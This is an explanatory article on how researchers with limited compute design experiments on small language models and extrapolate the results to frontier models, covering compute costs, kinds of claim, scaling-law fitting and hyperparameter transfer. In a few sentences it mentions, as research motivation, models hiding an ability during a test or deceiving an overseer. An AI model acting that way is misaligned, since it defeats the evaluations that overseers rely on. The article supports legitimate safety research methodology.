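# Multi-scale experiments for researchers without frontier compute

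## Why researchers extrapolate from small models, and what they can afford

A multi-scale experiment is a study that researchers repeat on AI models of several sizes to learn something about a model larger than any of them. The practice matters most to people outside the large AI companies. Academic and independent researchers who study the safety of language models want to know, for instance, whether a training method that makes a small model more honest still works on a large one, or whether a harmful tendency grows stronger with size. They worry most about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and nearly all of these come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. A university group cannot train a frontier model, so it has to train or modify much smaller models and then argue that the results carry over.

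Companies extrapolate from small models too. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, not final training runs, make up most of the cost of developing a model. Even a developer with a large budget therefore tries ideas at small sizes first. But the company eventually trains the large model and finds out whether its guess was right. An outside researcher usually can't do this, and has to argue for claims about the larger model from small-scale evidence alone.

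### What a training run consists of

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 34M model has 34 million and a 1B model has a billion. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Chip speed is measured in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second.

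Researchers usually measure progress by pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability q to the token that comes next, the loss on that token is −ln q, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

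In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict a huge and varied collection of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. That limits its use for safety research, because much of what the field studies, such as refusals or deception by an assistant, takes shape in post-training, and even an accurate forecast of the loss does not cover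 it.

Developers also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Anyone who has these checkpoints can see when a behaviour appeared without paying for the run again.

### What a run costs

For an ordinary ("dense") model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the compute c of a training run from the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d:

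c ≈ 6pd

The six comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. The model performs about two to produce a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long texts, but it is accurate enough for planning a budget. In "mixture-of-experts" models, where only some of the parameters are active for a given token, p should count only the active ones.

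A common rule of thumb, from 2022 work by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, is to train a model on 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now go well beyond that, since a small model with extra training takes less compute to run than a large one, but the rule is a convenient standard for comparing training compute. With d = 20p, the formula becomes c ≈ 6p × 20p = 120p². Training compute therefore grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

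| Parameters | Tokens (20 per parameter) | Compute in FLOP | Number of such runs in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 80 million | 1.9 × 10^15 | 52 billion |
| 34M | 680 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | 720 million |
| 134M | 2.7 billion | 2.2 × 10^18 | 46 million |
| 1B | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 830,000 |
| 3B | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 93,000 |

The last column uses 10^26 FLOP because frontier training runs now use roughly that much compute. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than this. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes post-training, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim was only about "most" models. Some runs elsewhere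 have used more. The largest known is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

If two models both follow the 20-token rule, their training compute scales with the square of their parameter count. A researcher with a millionth of a frontier compute budget can therefore train a model with about a thousandth of the parameters, roughly 0.9 billion instead of 0.9 trillion. A thousandfold difference in model size is still a long way to extrapolate a trend.

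The same quadratic scaling means that small experiments need very little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one 1B run takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134M, 1,024 at 34M or 65,536 at 4M. (Their model sizes go up by doubling, so the "1B" model has about 1.07 billion parameters and the ratios are slightly higher than in the table.) They compared two designs for the transformer, the standard language-model architecture, by training 639 models at 4M, 640 at 34M and 256 at 134M. By their estimates, the whole study of more than 1,500 training runs took about as much compute as four or five 1B models. Most of that went to the 134M runs, while the 4M models, each of which trains in under an hour on a single chip, used almost none.

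### What academic researchers have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for academics' access to GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Its survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and drew answers from 50 researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students. Typically they could use four GPUs for days at a time, while those with more access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Few could rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Owning is also cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100s, then the common data-centre GPU, cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

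The survey is now old, and its sample was small, with only fifty people who answered a call on Twitter, on Slack or by word of mouth. Nobody seems to have repeated it on a larger scale, and Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still relied on it in November 2026 to describe academic access. Newer figures come from the hardware that published papers report, rather than a survey.

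*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 6,000 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 and found a median of four GPUs per paper, though only about one paper in six stated a number. In a survey of first authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a count said they had used more GPUs than they reported. The most recent count, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences. Among the 2025 papers that reported a number of GPUs, 35.9% used one or two, about half used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper that year used hardware with a combined peak speed of 1,248 TFLOP/s, almost exactly that of four A100s.

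The results of a survey and two counts of published papers are all close to four data-centre GPUs. This agreement is reassuring, but the counts include papers by industry authors, who tend to have more GPUs, and they record the size of the machine but not how many hours it ran.

In Chen and colleagues' data, the median speed rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because of newer chips. Over the same period, frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, or roughly 3,000-fold in total. Total compute also depends on how long a job runs, but an academic could not close the resulting 200-fold gap by running jobs longer.

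Access to GPUs also varies widely around the average. One respondent to the 2024 survey worked at a liberal arts college that had only four gaming-class GPUs, in a desktop computer. The University of Texas at Austin says in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) that it has more than 5,000, though the whole campus and its partners share them. Public programmes help some institutions in between. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that provides computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024, while Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of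 2026.

Such a machine would perform about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, but no real training job reaches that speed. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training with default software settings took on average six times as long as the specifications implied, and that careful optimisation made it 4.3 times faster. A realistic week therefore yields between 1.2 × 10^20 and 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP, enough to train one to four 1B models at 20 tokens per parameter. A 10^26 FLOP run would take the same machine more than 3,000 years.

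Reproducing an existing model can take much more compute than the 20-token rule suggests. The open Pythia models, which researchers use heavily for comparisons across sizes, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that reproducing them on four A100s with optimised settings would take 3 days for the 160M model, 18 for the 1B, 71 for the 2.8B and 170 for the 6.9B. A patient group could train the 1B model, but a single run of the 6.9B would tie up the machine for about half a year.

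*Resource Democratization* surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found more concern about talent and data than about access to compute. That finding fits a field in which most projects never try to train a large model, but it is weak evidence about the researchers who want to train one.

### How small is small?

"Small" has no fixed meaning, but a 2026 workshop on small-scale language-model research allowed models of up to 3B parameters in its main track and set a soft limit of 10^20 FLOP for any single training run. Pretraining a 3B model at 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, eleven times the limit, and the largest model that fits under the limit at that ratio has about 0.9 billion parameters. The 3B allowance makes sense for work that starts from a model someone else has pretrained. The organisers give the example of a reinforcement-learning run on a 3B model that goes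 through 5,000 questions ten times, with four answers of up to 4,096 tokens to each. By the 6pd formula, the training takes about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, not counting the compute needed to generate the answers, so the limit is fairly generous for this kind of work.

A second track was for work that anyone could reproduce in a free notebook on Google's Colab service, using one GPU for at most twelve hours. Even an RTX 3090, a good desktop card, would perform at most 3 × 10^18 operations in that time, enough to train about one 134M-parameter model.

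### Ways to reach beyond the budget

Most academics already work within limits like these by leaving pretraining to others. In the 2024 survey, 70 to 80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, for running models or for training small ones, and only 17% reported pretraining experiments on models below 1B parameters. Researchers can still study questions about larger models in several ways, and many studies combine them. The most direct is a size sweep, which involves running the same experiment at several sizes, measuring how the result changes, and extending the trend with a statement of its uncertainty. A sweep need not involve any training, because some groups have released model suites, which are sets of models of different sizes that share one recipe and often come with their training data and checkpoints. Other researchers look inside a small model for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and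 argue that the behaviour will appear at any size where the same mechanism operates. Researchers can also shorten the extrapolation by working on a large open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters, or examining the model's internal activity as it runs, takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Finally, some questions concern the difference between two models more than the size of either, such as whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model without being fooled by it. A researcher can study this with two small models, one clearly more capable than the other, by assuming that the gap between them resembles the future gap between people and AI systems.

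## Deciding what kind of claim a small experiment can support

The choice among these approaches depends on what the researcher wants to conclude about the larger model. Showing that a behaviour can occur takes far less evidence than predicting how often a frontier model will produce it, and a study designed to show that a behaviour is possible usually can't support such a prediction.

### Five kinds of claim

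The least demanding claim is an existence claim, that something can happen at all. One clear case is enough if a control rules out the obvious alternative explanations. For example, models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ in capability, though many researchers assume they don't. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 3B models to nearly the same loss with a standard optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and with their own. Their optimiser improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 15%. This one case doesn't show how often such gaps occur, or whether this one would survive in a model a hundred times larger. Safety researchers investigate this kind of claim when they ask whether a model can hide an ability during a test.

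A trend claim is a claim that an effect grows or shrinks with scale. Supporting one requires running the same experiment at several well-separated sizes and keeping the rest of the recipe unchanged. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, and measured the share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. That share rose from 7.9% at 4M parameters to 28.1% at 134M, so larger models were less sensitive to poor settings, at least over that range.

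Predicting how large an effect will be at a particular target size is much harder. It requires a fitted curve, a realistic error range and preferably a test on a larger model left out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 runs at sizes from 4M to 34M parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged widely at larger sizes. Each curve flattens towards its own estimate of the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and models this small are too far from that level to locate it. Curves fitted to the same range of sizes did predict results well for models up to about ten times larger, but an academic may face a thousandfold gap in parameters.

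A claim about why something happens needs an intervention, in which the researcher changes only the suspected cause and checks whether the effect changes too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that models gained more from later fine-tuning when they were pretrained with more weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Those models also overfit less to the training text, and a simple linear classifier could separate their representations more easily. The paper offers these internal changes as a potential explanation, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports. To establish that explanation, someone would have to produce the same changes another way and check that the models still gain more from fine-tuning.

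A researcher may want to show only that one method beats another. This requires only the sign of the difference, so errors that affect both methods equally cancel out. The sign can still change with scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in whether the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal values, come before each main block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better from 4M to 134M. When Lourie and colleagues extrapolated with a separate irreducible error for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm. When they assumed a shared one, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm, as the field had after nearly three years of argument. The evidence for its advantage at the tested sizes is good, but the claim that it wins at every size depends on assuming that the two designs share an irreducible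 error.

### What can go wrong before any fitting

Sometimes a small model can't do the task it is tested on. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that is guessing will score about 25%, and so will a somewhat better model that still has to guess. This floor effect can hide a real difference between two methods. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two 130M models trained with different optimisers ended 0.017 apart in loss. Their average accuracies on seven standard tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%, and each model won some of the tasks. Models of this size score near chance on several of those tasks, so those tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. The loss gap was also tiny, under 2% in perplexity, so the similar accuracies are weak evidence about how the optimisers would compare in a larger model.

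A finer measure than accuracy often helps. Suppose training raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer from 5% to 20%, while one of the wrong answers stays above 20%. The model gets the question wrong both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.6. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve throughout.

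No measure helps if the behaviour depends on an ability the small model lacks altogether. A 100M-parameter model that never deceives its overseer may be honest, or it may be unable to work out what the overseer knows. Before drawing conclusions from the absence of a behaviour, a researcher should check that the model can produce the behaviour when trained or instructed to.

Large models also go through training stages that many small research models skip. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by pretraining models of up to 4B parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuning them on twelve tasks. For a 1B model with the Llama-2 architecture, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best average result after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Choosing by pretraining loss alone would therefore have led to a worse average on those tasks.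 At 4B, the same value was best on both measures, but with only one model and a few values tested, it is hard to tell whether the conflict fades with size.

They added supervised fine-tuning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, instead added reinforcement learning to check a finding that some models with lower pretraining loss were worse at mathematics, and the finding held. Adding a missing stage can overturn a small-scale result or leave it unchanged, and the practical way to find out is to add a low-compute version of the stage to the small model.

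Other comparisons fail because they change two things at once. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects how well a model does on tasks at a given loss. It made little difference among the models they trained themselves, but some models they had downloaded fell clearly off the curve. The downloaded models also shared one set of parameters between their input and output layers, which may have been the cause. Safety researchers have the same problem when they compare a 1B model from one developer with a 70B model from another. The models differ in training data and post-training as well as size, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour.

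### When loss can stand in for capability

Because floor effects spoil so many task scores, researchers who work with small models often compare pretraining loss instead and assume that capability follows. The best support for doing so comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each model they plotted its loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from the same recipe fell along a single curve of the form

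L_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where the two E terms are the irreducible errors on the general text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time and looked for a shift in the curve. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference, and the tokenizer and architecture made little. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way.

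Their results for a 417M Llama transformer and a 421M Mamba model illustrate both points. Each model was trained on about 8 billion tokens from one of three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a broader web collection), or a version of The Pile without copyrighted text.

| Training data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
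| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

On the same data, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16 in task loss. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have identical losses on general text but differ by 0.74 in task loss. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where their losses are 2.24 and 5.33 respectively. The C4 model is slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense.

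With the data fixed, then, a better architecture or optimiser mostly reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, without much changing what the model can do at that loss. A researcher can therefore compare two architectures by that compute alone, without knowing in advance which capabilities will matter. Lourie and colleagues call work that improves the model while holding the data fixed model-centric research, and work that improves the data while holding the model fixed data-centric research. Before relying on this correspondence between loss and capability to compare pre-norm and post-norm, they plotted accuracy against loss on a few easy tasks and found that both designs fell on the same line.

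The check is worth making because lower training loss does not always bring better task results, even on fixed data. Nakamura and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models more experts while keeping the number active for each token constant. Pretraining loss kept falling, as did the loss on general knowledge and common-sense questions, but the loss on mathematics fell and then rose. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a tight link between pretraining loss and task error in similar models, but results on some tasks were weaker when a smaller share of the model was active. The paper suggests this is because such models do less computation per answer. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a study of very deep networks, a standard design reached a slightly lower training loss than a new one called Keel but did worse on tasks.

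Together with the Nexus result, these cases suggest that the correspondence is a good default for ordinary architectures and optimisers, but less reliable for mathematical reasoning or very unusual designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only knowledge, common sense and simple reasoning, so equal loss is no evidence that two models will be equally honest or refuse the same requests.

### When the data changes

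Two models can reach the same average loss while predicting different parts of the text well. Their training data largely determines which parts. A new dataset can therefore improve either the loss or performance on the task a researcher cares about without improving the other.

This matters for a proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure for comparing their models. Different developers train on different data, so the correspondence alone can't justify the comparison. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the idea on 19 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and 2026. The base model's perplexity and the release date together predicted a combined benchmark score well. But at a fixed perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast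 as the score of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Better post-training probably accounts for much of the rise, though differences in pretraining data may contribute.

Developers nevertheless often choose their training data with small runs. They train a small "proxy" model on each candidate dataset and keep the dataset that gives the best result. Researchers usually train every proxy with the same hyperparameters to make the comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a flaw in this approach. The best settings depend on the data, so a comparison with fixed settings also tests how well each dataset happens to suit them. In one case, a 125M model did better on a standard web dataset than on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, but slightly raising the learning rate (the size of each training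 step) reversed the result.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified picture of a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on held-out text is roughly

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well a training step on the data lines up with the step that would lower the held-out loss, and b measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Cutting η by a factor of 100 shrinks the first term 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold. So with a tiny learning rate, the ranking of datasets depends almost entirely on a, which tends to order them the same way in small and large models.

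Their remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested it on 23 datasets, using larger models tuned separately for each dataset as the comparison. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. At the low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy they tried. The rankings improved on most task scores as well as on loss. This is strong evidence for models of up to 1B parameters, the largest size they tested, that see each piece of text once. The method ranks datasets but doesn't estimate how much better the top-ranked one will be.

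Lourie and colleagues say their approach applies only to model-centric work, which they consider perhaps its most important limitation. This matters especially for safety research, where many proposed methods change the data, for example by filtering dangerous material out of pretraining or adding documents about well-behaved AI systems. Researchers testing such methods have to measure the behaviour itself at every size, because they can't infer it from a matching loss.

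### Matching the design to the claim

| Kind of claim | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| Something can happen at all | One model that is able to do the task, with a matched control and several repeated runs |
| An effect grows or shrinks with scale | The same recipe at three or more well-separated sizes, using a measure that is off the floor at the smallest |
| How large an effect will be at a target size | A fitted curve with an error range, a test on a larger model left out of the fit, and a target not far beyond the data |
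| Why an effect happens | An intervention on the suspected cause alone, repeated at more than one size |
| One architecture or optimiser beats another | The same data for both, separate tuning at each size, and a comparison of the cost of reaching equal loss, with a few tasks as a check |
| One dataset beats another | Proxy runs at a very low learning rate or with separate tuning for each dataset, and direct measurement of the behaviour of interest |

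## Planning a sweep over model sizes

A claim about a trend requires a sweep over model sizes. The researcher has to choose the sizes, the amount of training data and the hyperparameters for each model, how many times to repeat each run, and which larger model to hold out of the fit as a test. Tuning the smallest models well matters most for whether the measured trend is real, but it is easy to neglect because nobody plans to use those models for anything else.

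### How many sizes, and how far apart

Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many close together. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to results plotted against the logarithm of model size, with the same measurement error at each size. Those errors affect the slope less when the sizes are more spread out. Models of 4M, 34M and 134M parameters give an estimate of the slope about 2.5 times as precise as models of 34M, 67M and 134M, and they take about a fifth less compute.

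The range of sizes has a lower limit, because a very small model may not follow the trend. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that the smallest Pythia models didn't help predict the larger ones, while the rest gave reliable predictions even for a model 34 times larger. The paper doesn't establish how best to space the sizes within the range.

Closer spacing makes sense when the aim is to find a minimum. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the best model size for each compute budget, so they trained 16 sizes from 5M to 901M parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the last. They also kept the ratio of width (how many values represent each token) to depth (the number of layers) between 32 and 64. Without a rule like this, an effect of the model's shape can be mistaken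 for an effect of its size.

### How much data at each size

For a sweep that tracks a behaviour, the simplest choice is the same number of tokens per parameter at every size. A sweep meant to predict loss needs more variety. The usual scaling law is

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

where p is the number of parameters, d the number of tokens, E the irreducible error, and the other letters are constants to fit. If every model trains on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and α and β are close, as they often are, the last two terms shrink together. The fit then can't tell whether a model would gain more from extra parameters or from extra data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues, as its title announces, that a sweep has to cover a range of ratios.

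Separate runs for every ratio would take a lot of compute, and whether one run can serve for several depends on the learning-rate schedule. The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate along a curve to a preset end point. A checkpoint from halfway has had only part of its decay, so it isn't comparable with a model whose schedule was set to end there. A warmup–stable–decay schedule instead raises the rate briefly, holds it constant and lowers it only at the end. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes branching off a copy of the stable run whenever a finished model was needed, and decaying only the copy while the main run continued.

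Lourie and colleagues got eight data budgets from every configuration by saving a checkpoint at each eighth of a run and training each one for 25% more steps with a falling learning rate. The main run and its eight branches together take 2.1 times the compute of the main run alone, whereas eight separate runs of the same lengths would take 5.6 times.

The saving seems to come with little loss of quality. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant learning rate with a final cooldown scales as predictably as a cosine schedule, and in the LLM-jp-4 team's comparison it reached a lower final loss. But eight results from one run are not independent, and a bad setting spoils all of them. They also share one warm-up, although the best warm-up length may vary with the length of training, a question *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices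 with Long-Term Gains* (2026) studies. Lourie and colleagues discarded the two shortest budgets because including them made the fit worse.

### Tuning every size

To find out how much tuning a sweep needs, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of 4M to 34M parameters. They used 67M and 134M models to make decisions along the way and kept 268M models for the final test. For each run they drew values for seven hyperparameters at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate, and fitted the law to the best results.

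With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Other refinements improved a law that was already recognisable. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, and choosing the best configuration separately for each data budget cut it by 50%.

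It helps to explain these numbers that the share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best rose from 7.9% at 4M to 28.1% at 134M. Four random draws have a 73% chance of including such a configuration at 134M but only a 28% chance at 4M, where reaching 73% takes 16 draws. Even a margin of 0.1 bits per character is loose, because at four or five characters per token it is about 0.3 in loss per token, far more than the difference between many pairs of methods.

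Fewer settings matter in larger models, too. Near the best configuration, the loss depends mainly on a few combinations of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues call the number of these combinations the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and found that it fell to one as their models grew. If repeat runs gave identical results, the gap between the best of M random draws and the true optimum would shrink roughly as M^(−2/γ). A search that needs 100 draws when γ = 2 would need about 14 to reach the same quality when γ = 1, and 858 when γ = 3.

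The figure of 256 is for a very broad search. A researcher who starts from a good published recipe and varies only the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text in each training step) will probably need fewer runs, but should still check that the best loss has stopped improving.

Poor settings hurt small models most, so they can create a trend where there is none. Suppose the best possible losses at three sizes are 4.0, 3.5 and 3.1, but a researcher uses the largest model's best settings at every size. If those settings add 0.4 to the loss at the smallest size and 0.1 at the middle one, the measured losses are 4.4, 3.6 and 3.1, and the improvement from smallest to largest appears to be 1.3 instead of 0.9. A new method that is no better than the baseline method, but is carefully tuned at every size, will then seem to help small models a lot and the largest not at all. If the new method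 were the badly tuned one, the same error could hide a real advantage of 0.4 at the smallest size.

### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

Errors of this kind once misled much of the field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size p grows with compute c as a power law, p ∝ c^a, with a = 0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.5. Under Kaplan's exponent, a researcher with ten times the compute should train a model 7.6 times larger on only 1.3 times the data. Under Hoffmann's, model size and data should each grow 3.2 times.

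The gap grows very large over a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model of about 67 billion parameters, with 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For the same compute, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives an optimal size of 3.8 trillion parameters. Their version corrected for batch size, with an exponent of 0.73, still gives about 0.8 trillion. According to Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's 2020 formula influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the data they trained on.

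Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the method one step at a time. They did more than 900 training runs across two collections of web text.

| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
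| Also decay the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Each of the three changes that mattered corrected an error that affected small models most. Leaving the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a prediction, out of the size count understated the size by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so some small models reached their best token count before the warm-up ended. A fixed batch of about half a million tokens gave the small models only a few hundred training steps at their best token count. Fixing the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the lowest compute budgets, but neither made much difference at the highest.

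In the last row of the table, the exponent reaches about 0.5 with a constant learning rate, which rules out learning-rate decay, the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had given. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) has since found the same pattern in models for particle physics, where the best model and dataset sizes grow at equal rates once the hyperparameters are properly scaled and there is enough data.

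Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, found that six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law, and that learning-rate decay mattered a great deal. But they were predicting the loss, while Porian and colleagues were estimating how to divide compute between parameters and data. A choice that barely affects one of these quantities can badly distort the other, so such choices are worth reporting even when they look harmless. The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, includes how many models the researchers trained, on how much data, and which parameters they counted.

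### Carrying good settings to larger models

A researcher who has tuned the small models still needs settings for the large ones. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of rules meant to keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Adam, a standard optimiser, changes every weight by about the learning rate at each step. At the start of training these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effect on the output grows in proportion to the width. μP cancels this growth by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by m when the width grows m-fold. For example, a hidden-layer rate of 0.008 at width 256 becomes 0.001 at width 2,048.

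*Tensor Programs V* (2022) is the standard reference for this kind of transfer. It tuned a 40M-parameter model and used the settings for a 6.7B one, and the search took about 7% of the compute of one pretraining run, according to *σTransfer* (2026). *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that later work extended the rules to depth and to mixture-of-experts models.

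The usual explanation of why μP works seems to be wrong for most of training. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the updates line up with the inputs in language models of different widths. The width-dependent effect that μP cancels disappeared soon after training began. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, and μP alone made the wide networks' updates too small.

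Weight decay can correct this. In PyTorch, the standard optimiser multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay setting. Late in training, the relative size of the updates depends on the product ηλ, so when μP divides η by m, multiplying λ by m keeps the product constant. In runs on 20 billion tokens with networks of up to 1B parameters, Kosson and colleagues got good transfer only with this adjustment. They conclude that μP mostly acts as an extra warm-up, and found that a longer explicit warm-up could largely replace it.

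Porian and colleagues instead fitted power laws to the best learning rate and batch size at each small model size. Their search used 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP, but they later found that models of up to 57M parameters would have led to similar settings with 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute for a 1B run at 20 tokens per parameter. With either method, the researcher still has to tune the small models thoroughly, because poor settings also carry over to larger models.

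### Repeat runs

A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The resulting noise in loss is small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300M model five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.008. With that much noise, the losses of two single runs should differ by about 0.023 before researchers treat the gap as real, or by 0.013 with three runs of each. Poor tuning can raise loss by twenty times as much as the seed noise, so *SPICE* (2026) reasonably uses one seed per configuration and uses the saved compute for tuning. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* also recommends training extra sizes, each with its own seed, rather than repeating the same size.

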